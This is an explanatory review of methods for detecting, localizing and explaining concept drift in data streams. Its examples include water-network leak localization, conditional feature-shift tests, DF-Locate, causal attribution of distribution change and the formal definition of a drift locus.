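# Explaining and Localizing Concept Drift: Which Features and Input Regions Changed

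## What does it mean to locate and explain concept drift?

Concept drift, or drift for short, is a change over time in the distribution that generates a system's data. Most machine learning assumes that the data a model learns from and the data it later runs on come from the same distribution. This assumption often fails because sensors age, patients grow older, shoppers change their habits and fraudsters change their methods. Drift detection is the task of noticing such a change and raising an alarm. Drift localization follows detection and finds the data points or input regions that the drift affects. Drift explanation describes the change so that a person can understand it and decide what to do.

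Leaks in a water network are a good example, because a company that learns only that one of its pipes is leaking does not know where to dig. In *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024) simulated leaks in L-Town, a virtual network that resembles parts of the old town of Limassol in Cyprus. They used simulated leaks because records of real ones rarely include the exact place and starting time. The area they used has 661 junctions, 764 pipes and only 29 pressure sensors, which take a reading every 15 minutes. Each run had one leak, between 7 and 19 millimetres across.

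A leak disturbs the pressure most at nearby sensors. Vaquet and colleagues therefore compared each sensor's readings from before and after the leak began, and picked the sensor with the clearest difference. That sensor was on average about five pipes from the leak for leaks of 11 millimetres or more, and about ten pipes away for 7-millimetre leaks. With so few sensors, even the nearest one is usually some pipes away. Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues (2023) found in *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations*, a companion study of the same network, that a randomly chosen sensor is about 30 pipes away.

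### Streams, windows and distributions

A data stream is a sequence of observations that keeps arriving. Each observation, written X, consists of features, such as the 29 pressures at one moment in L-Town. Some streams also carry a label Y, the answer a model should give for X, such as the diagnosis for a set of symptoms. A distribution specifies the probability of each value or combination of values. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of the label for a given input.

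Drift can change which inputs occur or what a given input means. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives an everyday example of each. When a weather model trained on autumn data starts to receive winter data, different inputs occur, but any given input still indicates the same weather. This is virtual drift, a change in P(X). When a new strain of an illness appears, the same symptoms may point to a different disease. This is real drift, a change in P(Y|X). The two often occur together.

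Virtual drift shows in the inputs alone, but finding real drift typically requires labels, as Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. Labels can arrive late or never. The L-Town stream has no labels, so any drift in it is virtual. Despite its name, virtual drift can also matter to a model's decisions. Some authors reserve "concept drift" for real drift and call the virtual kind "data drift", but a growing share of the literature uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y.

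Drift also varies in pace. An abrupt drift happens at one moment, as when a pipe bursts. In a gradual drift, the old and new distributions alternate, with the new one appearing more and more often. An incremental drift passes through intermediate states, as when a climate warms. In a recurring drift, an old distribution returns, as shopping habits do every December.

An analyst can observe a distribution only through samples, so most methods cut the stream into windows, batches of data from one stretch of time, and compare a "before" window with an "after" window. The length of the windows can strongly affect which changes a method finds. In L-Town, water use follows a weekly rhythm. With one-day windows, the method that Vaquet and colleagues used to date changes flagged the weekends. With windows of two weeks or more, seasonal change outweighed the leak. Windows of exactly one week worked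 because each held one full weekly cycle.

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that the drift one perceives depends as much on the windows as on the world. In their example, the average of a stream climbs in steps from 0 to 10. An analyst who splits the record in the middle compares two halves whose averages differ by about 5, half of the real change. The paper also calls drift detection ill-posed, partly because hardly anyone can check whether an alarm on a real stream was right. In tests on 11 streams, ordinary classifiers without a drift detector often beat classifiers that used one.

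That result counts against using drift detectors to trigger retraining. It matters less when people monitor a system in order to repair it, because retraining a model doesn't fix a broken pipe. But the window problem affects localization just as much. If the cut between the windows is badly placed, both contain a mix of old and new data, which makes it harder to tell where the change occurred and how large it is.

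### Five questions about a drift

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 130 publications, groups three questions about a drift under "drift understanding": when it happened, how severe it is and where in the input space it lies. *One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024), a survey, lists five questions: whether, when, how much, where and what.

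Knowing *whether* there is drift lets an operator open an investigation or a program start retraining. Knowing *when* it began separates obsolete data from current data. Alarms are a poor guide to the start time because they come after the change, once the detector has seen enough new data to respond. Knowing *how much* drift there is helps in choosing a remedy. After a mild drift it may be enough to adjust the existing model, while after a severe one it can be better to discard the model and train another. Lu and colleagues add that few adaptation methods use this information, even when a detector supplies it.

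Knowing where drift occurred can let an operator keep most of the old data. Lu and colleagues give an example with points spread evenly over a square of side 10. The line x₁ + x₂ = 8 separates the two classes at first, and the line x₁ + x₂ = 9 separates them later. Only points in the strip between the lines have changed class, and the strip covers 8.5% of the square. An operator who knows this can discard the old labels in the strip and keep the other 91.5%, while one who knows only that drift has occurred may discard everything. Analysts can also use the location of drift to tell which earlier analyses need redoing, and factory staff can use it to tell which items to inspect.

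Even a complete answer to *where* drift occurred is sometimes useless. When a sensor degrades, every data point after the onset contains a wrong value, so the drift affects all of them. The operator needs to know *what* happened, in this case that the sensor now reads too low. In the companion study, Vaquet and colleagues distinguish leaks from sensor faults in a network. A leak changes the pressure itself, and under their assumptions the effect fades exponentially with distance. A faulty sensor affects only its own readings. Both can set off the same alarm, but a leak requires digging, while a faulty sensor needs to be replaced. Their best method identified the faulty sensor about 99% of the time. However, they evaluated leaks and faults in separate experiments, so this result does not establish that the method can tell one from the other.

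Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer think that a drift explanation cannot be formally defined, because a good explanation depends on who needs it and for what. They would welcome a different kind of explanation for every use. Localization, however, has an exact definition based on a simple idea about time.

### Drift as dependence between data and time

Attach to each data point X a time stamp T. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, proved that, under mild technical conditions, there is drift if and only if X and T are statistically dependent. Two quantities are independent when knowing one is no help in guessing the other. In symbols, there is no drift when

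P(X in A and T in W) = P(X in A) × P(T in W)

for every set of inputs A and every stretch of time W. The reason is easy to see. If the distribution of X is the same at all times, then a data point carries no information about its date. If the distribution changes, some data points are more typical of one period than of another, and one can use them to guess the date.

A small table with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose one pressure sensor takes 100 readings before a suspected leak and 100 after it.

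| Pressure | Before | After | Share from "after" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| High | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| All readings | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Of the sensor's 200 pressure readings, 20% are low and half were taken after the suspected leak. If pressure and time were independent, 10% of the readings would be both low and taken after the suspected leak. In fact, 30 readings (15%) are. So pressure and time are dependent, and the sensor's readings drifted.

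The last column also shows where the drift is. A medium reading is as likely to come from the "after" window as a reading drawn at random from the whole pile, so knowing that it is medium doesn't help date it. A low reading is more likely to come from "after" and a high one from "before", so the drift lies in the low and high bands. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2026) defines the location of drift in general as the set of all inputs x for which P(T | X = x) ≠ P(T). Each band is therefore compared with the overall share of "after" readings. If the "after" window held twice as many readings as the "before" window, an unaffected band would show 67% in the last column instead of 50%.

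With 29 sensors there are too many combinations of values to tabulate, so we can instead train an ordinary classifier, called a domain classifier, to predict which window a data point came from. In the example, the rule "low means after, high means before, toss a coin for medium" is right for 120 of the 200 readings on average, compared with 100 for guessing. If a classifier beats guessing on data it was not trained on, there is drift, and the drift affects the inputs whose window it predicts confidently. Examining the classifier then shows which features it relies on. Vaquet and colleagues did this for L-Town leaks in the companion study. Their best domain classifier led them to a sensor 5.1 pipes from the leak on average, compared with 8.0 when they compared one sensor at a time. The median was five pipes for both methods, so the better average came from fewer large misses.

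The same idea covers real drift, except that Y and T must be dependent even among data points with the same X. If patients with identical symptoms received one diagnosis in one year and another in the next, P(Y|X) would have changed, and the diagnosis would help identify which year a record came from.

Dependence on time is a broad criterion that includes changes nobody cares about. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2020) built a detector on it in *Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)*. DAWIDD checks for dependence between data and time within a single block of data, so it doesn't need two windows. On the L-Town leaks it scored below the two-window detectors. Vaquet and colleagues attribute this to the daily and weekly cycles, which also depend on time. The two-window methods could cancel out the cycles by comparing whole weeks.

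### The statistical vocabulary

Two windows of data never match exactly, even without drift. An analyst can use a hypothesis test to decide whether the difference between them is too large to attribute to chance. The analyst starts with the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, then computes the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value counts as evidence of drift.

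One way to get a p-value is a permutation test, which shuffles the time stamps many times and recomputes the difference after each shuffle. Shuffling breaks any link between X and T, so the shuffled data show how large a difference chance alone produces. For the table above, about one shuffle in 4,000 gives counts as lopsided as the real ones.

This arithmetic assumes that the data points are independent. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer explain that ballots are more or less independent, but successive temperature measurements are not. Pressures taken 15 minutes apart are also dependent, so p-values calculated from them can greatly overstate the evidence. Vaquet and colleagues used p-values more safely by choosing the sensor with the smallest one, which depends on the order of the p-values and not on their exact size.

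Testing many features at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an analyst tests each of 29 sensors and treats any p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a change. If there is no leak and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 77%. A correction for multiple tests makes the threshold stricter. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0017 here. The stricter threshold also makes small changes harder to detect.

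Researchers often evaluate localization methods by ROC-AUC. A method scores each data point by how strongly it seems to drift, and ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen drifting point scores higher than a randomly chosen non-drifting one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC needs no threshold, which makes comparisons fair but slightly overstates how well the methods would work in practice, where an operator has to choose a threshold without knowing which points drifted.

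### From by-product to research problem

Localization began as a by-product of detection. The kdq-tree, a detector from 2006, divides the input space into cells and compares how many points from each window fall into each cell. It was designed to raise an alarm, but the cells with the largest mismatch also indicate where the change is. Many later detectors work similarly, but few of their designers used them to localize drift. In 2024, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer found few dedicated localization methods, and only one approach that applied the wider range of explainable AI methods to drift in general. In a 2026 paper, Hinder and colleagues list a handful of localization methods, nearly all of which compare the dates of a local group of points with the dates of the whole sample.

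A method can detect drift reliably but need much more data to identify exactly which categories changed. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) includes a simulation with five categories of data, two of which drift. With 500 cases in each window, the test for drift decisively rejects the null hypothesis, but the method identifies exactly the right two categories only 61% of the time. That figure rises to 83% with 1,000 cases and 98% with 5,000.

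## Which features changed?

The simplest way to find out which features changed is to test each one separately, comparing its marginal distribution (the distribution of that feature alone) in the "before" and "after" windows. For a numerical feature, such as the pressure at one sensor, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It compares the share of readings at or below a value x in each window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares across all values of x. It is 0 when the two distributions match exactly and 1 when every reading in one window lies below every reading in the other.

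The pressure table in the previous section gives a statistic of 0.20. The share of low readings rose from 10% in the "before" window to 30% in the "after" window, and the combined share of low and medium readings rose from 60% to 80%. An analyst who runs one test per feature also needs the Bonferroni correction.

### How much did each feature change?

A p-value depends on both the size of the change and the amount of data, so even a trivial change has a tiny p-value in a large enough sample. To compare how much features drifted, the analyst needs a distance between distributions. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) introduced one, called drift magnitude. In *Understanding Concept Drift*, Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017) used it to build a "concept drift map", which records the drift in single features and in combinations of features.

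They measure drift by the total variation distance. For a feature or group of features Z, it is

σ(Z) = ½ × Σ |P_before(z) − P_after(z)|

where the sum runs over all values z. The result is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the pressure table it is half of 0.20 + 0 + 0.20, which is again 0.20. The sum needs separate values, so Webb and colleagues first sort each numerical feature into five equally full bins.

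One of their maps covers electricity prices and demand in two Australian states, New South Wales and Victoria, from 1996 to 1998. For each day, they compared the previous 30 days with the next 30. Until 2 May 1997, the recorded price and demand for Victoria were constant, so all the drift came from New South Wales. On that date the states began to trade electricity, and the Victorian features and the amount of power transferred started to drift strongly. A single drift score for the whole dataset would have risen on the same day without showing which features caused the rise.

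The ranking of features can depend on the time windows being compared. In a dataset of airline flights, time of day contributed most to day-to-day drift for most of the record, but the airports and flight lengths changed most from week to week.

Webb and colleagues also prove that adding a feature to Z can never lower σ(Z). With many features, small differences add up until σ(Z) is close to its maximum of 1, regardless of what changed. This is a good reason to look at small groups of features and not to compare the drift of a pair directly with the drift of a single feature.

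A conditional version measures how one feature changed among cases that agree on another. For a feature A given a feature B, it is

σ(A|B) = Σ_b ½[P_before(b) + P_after(b)] × ½ Σ_a |P_before(a|b) − P_after(a|b)|

The inner sum is the drift in A among cases with B = b. The outer sum averages this over the values of B, giving more weight to common ones. Webb and colleagues use the formula to measure drift in the features given the class label and in the label given the features. They applied it to satellite images of French farmland from May and November 2013, with the land use of each point as the label. Indices of vegetation and leaf water changed greatly on wheat fields, which carry a full crop in May and none in November, but hardly changed on maize fields, which are bare on both dates.

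Across all the fields together, Webb and colleagues found relatively little drift in each of those two indices alone, but a lot when they paired either index with most other features. Tests of single features can miss some or, in the worst case, all of this kind of drift.

### When every feature passes its own test

Suppose A and B are yes/no features, and each window holds 1,000 cases.

| | Before | After |
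|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | 250 | 400 |
| A yes, B no | 250 | 100 |
| A no, B yes | 250 | 100 |
| A no, B no | 250 | 400 |

In both windows, A and B are each "yes" in 500 cases. Both marginal distributions stay at 50%, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the total variation distance are exactly 0 for each feature, and more data would not make the drift detectable with either measure.

The joint distribution of A and B changed substantially. Each cell's share changed by 0.15, so the total variation distance is half of 4 × 0.15, or 0.30. Among cases where B is "yes", the share with A "yes" rose from 0.5 to 0.8. A domain classifier given only one of the features can do no better than chance at identifying which window a case came from. A classifier given both can predict "after" when A and B agree and "before" otherwise, which is correct for 800 of the "after" cases and 500 of the "before"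 cases, or 65% overall.

### Testing each feature given all the others

*Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2020) considers an attacker who takes over one sensor in a network and replays its readings from the day before. These have the right marginal distribution, so testing that sensor alone doesn't reveal the attack, but they are no longer consistent with the readings of neighbouring sensors.

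Kulinski and colleagues therefore test each feature's conditional distribution given all the others. Write x_j for the value of feature j, x_−j for the values of all the other features, p for the "before" distribution and q for the "after" distribution. The hypotheses for feature j are:

- **Null hypothesis:** q(x_j | x_−j) = p(x_j | x_−j) for every x_−j.
- **Alternative:** q(x_j | x_−j) ≠ p(x_j | x_−j) for at least one x_−j.

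To measure the disagreement they define the expected conditional distance

γ_j = E[φ(p(x_j | x_−j), q(x_j | x_−j))]

where φ is any measure of the difference between two distributions and E averages over the values of the other features. If φ is the total variation distance, γ is 0.30 for both A and B in the four-cell example.

The conditional distributions are hard to estimate. With 25 sensors, hardly any two cases have the same values for the 24 sensors other than x_j. One option is to use the most similar cases, but this is slow, and in many dimensions even the nearest cases can be far away. Another is to fit a density model, a formula for the probability of any combination of values, to each window. Computing a conditional distribution from a complex density model normally requires evaluating the model at many values of x_j, and repeating this for every feature.

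Kulinski and colleagues avoid this with a short piece of calculus. By the definition of conditional probability,

log p(x) = log p(x_j | x_−j) + log p(x_−j)

The last term does not contain x_j, so it disappears when we differentiate with respect to x_j:

∂ log p(x) / ∂x_j = ∂ log p(x_j | x_−j) / ∂x_j

The left side is one component of the gradient of log p(x). The right side is the slope of the log conditional density of feature j. So one gradient contains the conditional slopes of all the features, and standard software computes it in one forward and one backward pass through the model. Under mild conditions the slopes are enough to compare the distributions. If two log densities have the same slope everywhere, they differ by a constant, and the constant must be zero because both densities integrate to 1. The test statistic for feature j is the average squared difference between the two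 slopes:

γ_j = E[(∂ log p(x)/∂x_j − ∂ log q(x)/∂x_j)²]

To find out how large γ_j can get by chance, the method pools the two windows, draws new pairs of samples from the pool and recomputes the statistic. It raises an alarm if any feature exceeds its Bonferroni threshold, then names the feature with the largest statistic. This ranking is needed because a compromised sensor also changes the conditional distributions of its uncompromised neighbours. In the four-cell example the two features tie. In a larger network the compromised sensor usually has the largest statistic, because it has lost its relationship with all its neighbours, while each neighbour has lost only one.

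Kulinski and colleagues simulated networks of 25 sensors in which at most one was compromised. They varied the mutual information between a sensor in the middle of the network and the other sensors. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about that sensor from the others, and is 0 when nothing can be. Precision is the share of alarms that occurred during an attack and identified the compromised sensor. Recall is the share of attacks in which the method raised an alarm and identified the compromised sensor.

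| Mutual information | Precision, gradient test | Recall, gradient test | Recall, marginal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because the simulated attack shuffled the compromised sensor's readings, which leaves the marginal distribution unchanged. They show that marginal tests miss this kind of attack, but not how often those tests miss ordinary faults, many of which do change the marginal distribution. The conditional test finds only 13% of attacks when the sensor is almost independent of the others, because a replay then has almost no dependence to disrupt.

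Three compromised sensors were harder to find, even though the method was given the number of compromised sensors. At a mutual information of 0.2, recall was about 0.8 in three of the four network layouts and 0.50 in the fourth, where the links between sensors were random. Simulations with a sliding window showed that naming sensors takes more data than raising an alarm. In a grid of sensors, lengthening the window from 200 to 1,000 samples raised recall for naming sensors from 0.53 to 0.81 but lowered the precision of the alarm from 0.81 to 0.60.

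Kulinski and colleagues then simulated attacks on real data on household energy use, gas sensor readings and COVID-19 deaths in ten US states. When they shuffled the time order of the data beforehand, the test identified the right sensor in 96%, 75% and 45% of attacks respectively. With the data in their natural order, these figures fell to 1.3%, 2.3% and 0%.

The reason is that real series drift even without an attack. With the ordinary way of setting thresholds, the test raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was an attack. The results above come from a version that sets its thresholds on stretches of clean data in their natural order. These thresholds allow for normal drift, but they are so high that the attacks don't exceed them. A more flexible density model detected 63% of attacks on the energy data in natural order, but it identified the right sensor in only 4%. Kulinski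 and colleagues conclude that distinguishing harmful drift from harmless drift is difficult, and sometimes impossible, without further assumptions. They already assume that the attacker controls only some of the sensors and that no sensor's values cause another's.

### Removing features until the drift is gone

A different approach is to ask which features an analyst would have to delete to make the drift disappear. Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, define the changed features as the smallest set whose removal leaves the remaining features with the same joint distribution in both windows. Checking every possible set is out of the question when there are thousands of features. Their algorithm, DF-Locate, searches step by step:

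1. **Train a domain classifier.** The classifier is a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote. DF-Locate trains it on 80% of the data, tests it on the other 20%, and repeats this five times with different splits. Twice the balanced accuracy (the accuracy averaged over the two windows) minus 1 gives an estimate of the total variation distance. In the four-cell example, an accuracy of 65% gives 0.30.
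2. **Rank the features.** Each feature gets an importance score for how much it helps the trees to separate the windows.
3. **Remove the top features.** DF-Locate goes down the ranking until the scores add up to a threshold, and deletes those features that score above average. The threshold is proportional to the estimated distance, so a weak drift leads to few deletions at a time.
4. **Repeat.** It trains a new forest on the remaining features. It stops when the estimated distance is 0.02 or less, when half of the features are gone, or when no feature qualifies for removal.
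5. **Refine.** It plots the estimated distance against the number of deleted features and looks for the bend where the curve flattens. Deletions after the bend barely reduced the drift, so DF-Locate treats them as false alarms and restores those features.

The repetition matters because one strongly drifting feature can be enough to separate the windows. The first forest may then rarely use a weaker feature that also drifted, so the weaker one shows up only after the strong one is removed.

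Barrabés and colleagues tested DF-Locate on 12 datasets, ranging from 8 gas sensor features to 198,473 positions in dog DNA. They randomly split each dataset in half and tampered with 5%, 10% or 25% of the features in one half. The ten kinds of tampering included replacing values with random numbers, adding slight noise, shuffling values between cases, and replacing values with predictions from similar cases. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect answer.

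DF-Locate had the best average F1 for nine of the ten kinds of tampering. It beat the conditional tests of Kulinski and colleagues even when those tests were given the number of tampered features and DF-Locate was not. Two methods that score features one at a time did well when the tampering changed marginal distributions, but failed completely on the two kinds of tampering that only shuffled values. DF-Locate did worse on the datasets with the most features.

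DF-Locate is also slow because it keeps training new forests. In *Feature Shift Localization Network*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network, FSL-Net, on 1,350 other datasets with simulated tampering. FSL-Net takes summaries of the two windows and outputs the probability that each feature changed, without retraining on new data. Its mean F1 on the same benchmark was 0.894, comparable to DF-Locate's, and it was about 36 times faster on average. On a dataset of health traits from UK Biobank, it took 2 minutes, while DF-Locate took up to 13 hours. DF-Locate was better at finding very slight tampering.

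These scores are weak evidence about data that drift naturally. The two halves of each dataset come from a random split, so they have the same distribution before the tampering. The conditional tests also worked well on data like this, but their performance collapsed when the data were in their natural order.

Both methods also assume that most features did not change. The answer depends on this assumption when only the relationships between features changed. In the four-cell example, neither A nor B shows a change by itself, so deleting either one removes the drift, and the two answers are equally small. Barrabés and colleagues point out that the problem has no solution when there are as many tampered features as untampered ones and each group looks normal by itself. If a third feature C had always agreed closely with B and still did, the evidence would point to A.

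### Which features are responsible?

The smallest set of features to delete can include some that drifted only because another feature did. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, 2020) gives the example of a closed cylinder of gas. Heating it raises both the temperature and the pressure. DF-Locate would have to delete both features, because each has drifted. But the relationship between pressure and temperature hasn't changed, so an engineer only needs to know about the temperature.

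Hinder and colleagues call a set of features drift-inducing if the distribution of all the other features, given that set, has not changed. Temperature alone is such a set because the distribution of pressure at each temperature is the same as before. The set of all features trivially qualifies, so they look for minimal sets, from which no feature can be dropped. A feature is drift-inducing if it belongs to a minimal set. A feature that drifts but belongs to no minimal set, such as pressure, is faithfully drifting.

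This division is not always unique. If pressure were exactly proportional to temperature, each would determine the other, and either alone would be a minimal set. Hinder and colleagues prove that the division is unique if the data have a strictly positive density, which means roughly that no combination of values is impossible. In the example, a little random variation in the pressure is enough to ensure this.

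Under that assumption, they also prove a link to domain classifiers. A feature is drift-inducing exactly when it helps predict the time of a case even when all the other features are known. A faithfully drifting feature helps only when some of the others are missing. The condition for a drift-inducing feature is the same as the alternative hypothesis of Kulinski and colleagues, that the feature's distribution given all the others has changed. In the four-cell example, both A and B are drift-inducing.

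Hinder and colleagues tested two algorithms on simulated networks of 25 features. The better one, based on tests of conditional independence, identified non-drifting features almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.98 or more. Its scores were between 0.82 and 0.91 for faithfully drifting features and between 0.46 and 0.81 for drift-inducing ones. The other algorithm took about 20 seconds instead of about two minutes, but it found almost none of the faithfully drifting features on four of the six network types. Detecting that a feature drifted was therefore much easier than determining whether its drift came from another feature.

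The word "inducing" can also mislead. Suppose nobody heats the cylinder, but the pressure gauge starts to read too low. The temperature hasn't changed, but its relationship to the pressure readings has, so the distribution of temperature given pressure has changed too. This makes temperature drift-inducing by the definition, which picks out the features needed to describe the drift. These can include a healthy feature that influences a faulty one.

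### Attributing the change to causal mechanisms

Separating the healthy thermometer from the faulty gauge requires knowledge of what causes what. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, assume that the analyst has a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable:

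P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

Each factor is a causal mechanism, which describes how a variable responds to its direct causes. For the cylinder, the factors are P(temperature) and P(pressure | temperature). Heating changes only the first, and a faulty gauge changes only the second. Budhathoki and colleagues argue that the test of Kulinski and colleagues cannot explain why a feature changed, because it conditions on all other features, including effects, rather than only on direct causes.

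To measure each mechanism's share of the change, they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, the average over the new distribution of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It has the convenient property that the divergence of the whole distribution is the sum of the divergences of the mechanisms:

D(new joint ‖ old joint) = Σ_j D(new mechanism of X_j ‖ old mechanism of X_j)

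In the four-cell example, the total is 0.19, using natural logarithms. If A causes B, A's mechanism has not changed, because A is still "yes" half the time. B's response to A has changed, so all 0.19 belongs to B. If B causes A, all 0.19 belongs to A. The counts are the same in both cases, so the attribution depends entirely on the causal direction.

Estimated mechanisms always differ a little between two samples, even when the real ones are the same. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether each variable is independent of time once its direct causes are known. If it is, they assign it a contribution of zero and estimate its mechanism from both samples together.

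When the outcome of interest is a single number, such as average sales, the contributions no longer simply add up, because they depend on the order in which we update the mechanisms. Suppose a shop goes from 100 visitors a day, of whom 10% buy something, to 200 visitors, of whom 20% do. Daily sales rise from 10 to 40. If we update the number of visitors first, this adds 10 sales and the higher buying rate then adds 20. If we update the buying rate first, it adds 10 and the extra visitors then add 20. Budhathoki and colleagues average each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. This assigns 15 of the 30 extra sales to each mechanism.

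One case study compared men and women, instead of two periods, in US census records from 1994. In its graph, education affected occupation and income, and occupation affected income. Almost all of the difference in income came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same level of education tended to have different occupations. The contributions of education, and of income given education and occupation, were close to zero. This shows where the difference arises, but not why the occupations differ, and a graph with more variables, such as working hours or field of study, could divide the difference in another way.

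The method needs a correct graph that stays the same throughout, and Budhathoki and colleagues leave open how badly a wrong graph distorts the results. Unmeasured common causes also invalidate the factorization. Statistical tests can usually narrow the graph down only to a group of candidates, so the census study used background knowledge to set the direction of the arrows. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) uses the same attribution with a graph learned from data, so the attribution can be no more reliable than the algorithm that learned the graph.

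*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the causal model changed. Its taxonomy includes changes to the causal graph, which the attribution method rules out. The paper calls the label the target.

| Type of drift | What changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | The distribution of a variable that has no causes in the graph | The weather gets warmer |
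| Endogenous | How a variable responds to its causes | A pressure gauge starts to read low |
| Target | How the target responds to its causes | A patient becomes resistant to a drug |
| Confounder | A common cause of a feature and the target | Patients are more severely ill, which affects both their treatment and their recovery |
| Structural | Which variables cause which | A new tax starts to affect demand |

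The categories matter because a change in a confounder can be mistaken for a change in a treatment's effect. If doctors mostly treat the sickest patients, a rise in severe illness can make a treatment look worse even though it works as well as before. Someone who noticed only that the relationship between treatment and recovery had changed might wrongly stop using the treatment.

Barboza and colleagues simulated each type of drift and measured how much the features' distribution changed, how much the relationship between features and target changed, and how much accuracy a classifier lost. They conclude that each type leaves a characteristic pattern. Their results support this most clearly for target drift, which changed the relationship but not the features' distribution. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all changed both, and differed only in how much accuracy the classifier typically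 lost, though those ranges overlapped. Structural drift had no consistent pattern. An analyst who saw both the distribution and the relationship change could not tell from those changes which of several causes was responsible.

Barboza and colleagues acknowledge that distinct patterns do not make the cause identifiable. Identifying it may require assumptions that real data rarely satisfy, such as the absence of unmeasured common causes. One remedy they suggest is data from interventions, in which someone deliberately changes a variable and records what follows. In the four-cell example, an experimenter could set A's value after the drift and see whether B still agrees with it 80% of the time. If it does, A affects B, and B's mechanism is the one that changed. If B stays at 50% however the experimenter sets A, either B affects A or something unmeasured affects both.

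## Which regions of the input space changed?

When a change affects only certain combinations of feature values, a list of changed features does not show which cases to inspect. Suppose a shop records the hour and amount of each sale, and compares 1,000 sales from before a price rise with 1,000 from after it.

| Region | Before | After | P(after given the region) | Information about time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
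| Daytime sales | 400 | 400 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Small evening sales | 300 | 450 | 0.60 | 0.029 bits |
| Large evening sales | 300 | 150 | 0.33 | 0.082 bits |

Each window has 600 evening sales, so a test that compares only the numbers of day and evening sales finds no drift. The amount did drift. If 300 daytime sales are small in each window, the total number of small sales rose from 600 to 750. An analyst who tested the amount alone might conclude that customers now spend less at all hours, although daytime customers behave as they did before.

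The last column measures how much the region of a sale helps in guessing its window. If p is the share of the region's sales that come from "after", and the windows are equally large, the information is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The measure is 0 when the region gives no information about time and 1 bit when the region fully determines it. Large evening sales give the most information about time because they halved, which is a bigger change than a rise by half.

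### Why "where" needs a definition

Drift is a difference between two whole distributions, and *One or two things we know about concept drift* points out that this difference gives no information about any single point. Comparing the probability of each input before and after does not work for a continuous feature, because every exact value has probability zero in both windows. Comparing densities helps little, because it can mark almost every point as changed. If a bell curve slides slightly to the right, its density changes everywhere except at the one point where the old and new curves cross.

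Another method divides the input space into a grid and compares the share of data in each cell over time. It can detect movement between cells but not within them. For example, a value that drifts from 0 towards 1/8 stays in one cell if the cells are 1/8 wide, but crosses a border halfway through if they are 1/16 wide. The result therefore depends on a grid that the analyst chose before seeing the drift.

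Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, get round this by turning the question around with Bayes' theorem. For a set of inputs A and a stretch of time W,

P(X in A | T in W) = [P(X in A) / P(T in W)] × P(T in W | X in A)

The fraction in brackets depends only on how common the inputs and the times are separately, not on any link between them, so the last factor contains all the information about the drift. That factor is also meaningful for a single input. For example, it gives the probability that a sale of 40 euros at 7 p.m. comes from the "after" window.

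The *minimal drift locus* is the set of inputs for which the answer differs from the overall share:

L = {x : P(T | X = x) ≠ P(T)}

In the shop, half of all sales come from "after". The proportion is the same in the daytime region, so that region lies outside L. Both evening regions belong to L.

Equivalently, a drift locus is any region that makes up the same share of the data at all times and whose removal leaves data that do not drift. The evening sales meet both conditions, because their share is 60% in each window and the remaining daytime sales are unchanged. The entire input space also meets them trivially, so the definition asks for the smallest such region. Small evening sales alone do not qualify, because large evening sales would still become less common in the remaining data.

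*Localization of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) supplied the theory behind this definition. When there are finitely many time points, such as "before" and "after", the minimal locus exists and is unique, apart from inputs with probability zero. It is non-empty if and only if there is drift. So for two windows, there is always exactly one correct answer to where the drift is, although a finite sample may not be enough to find it.

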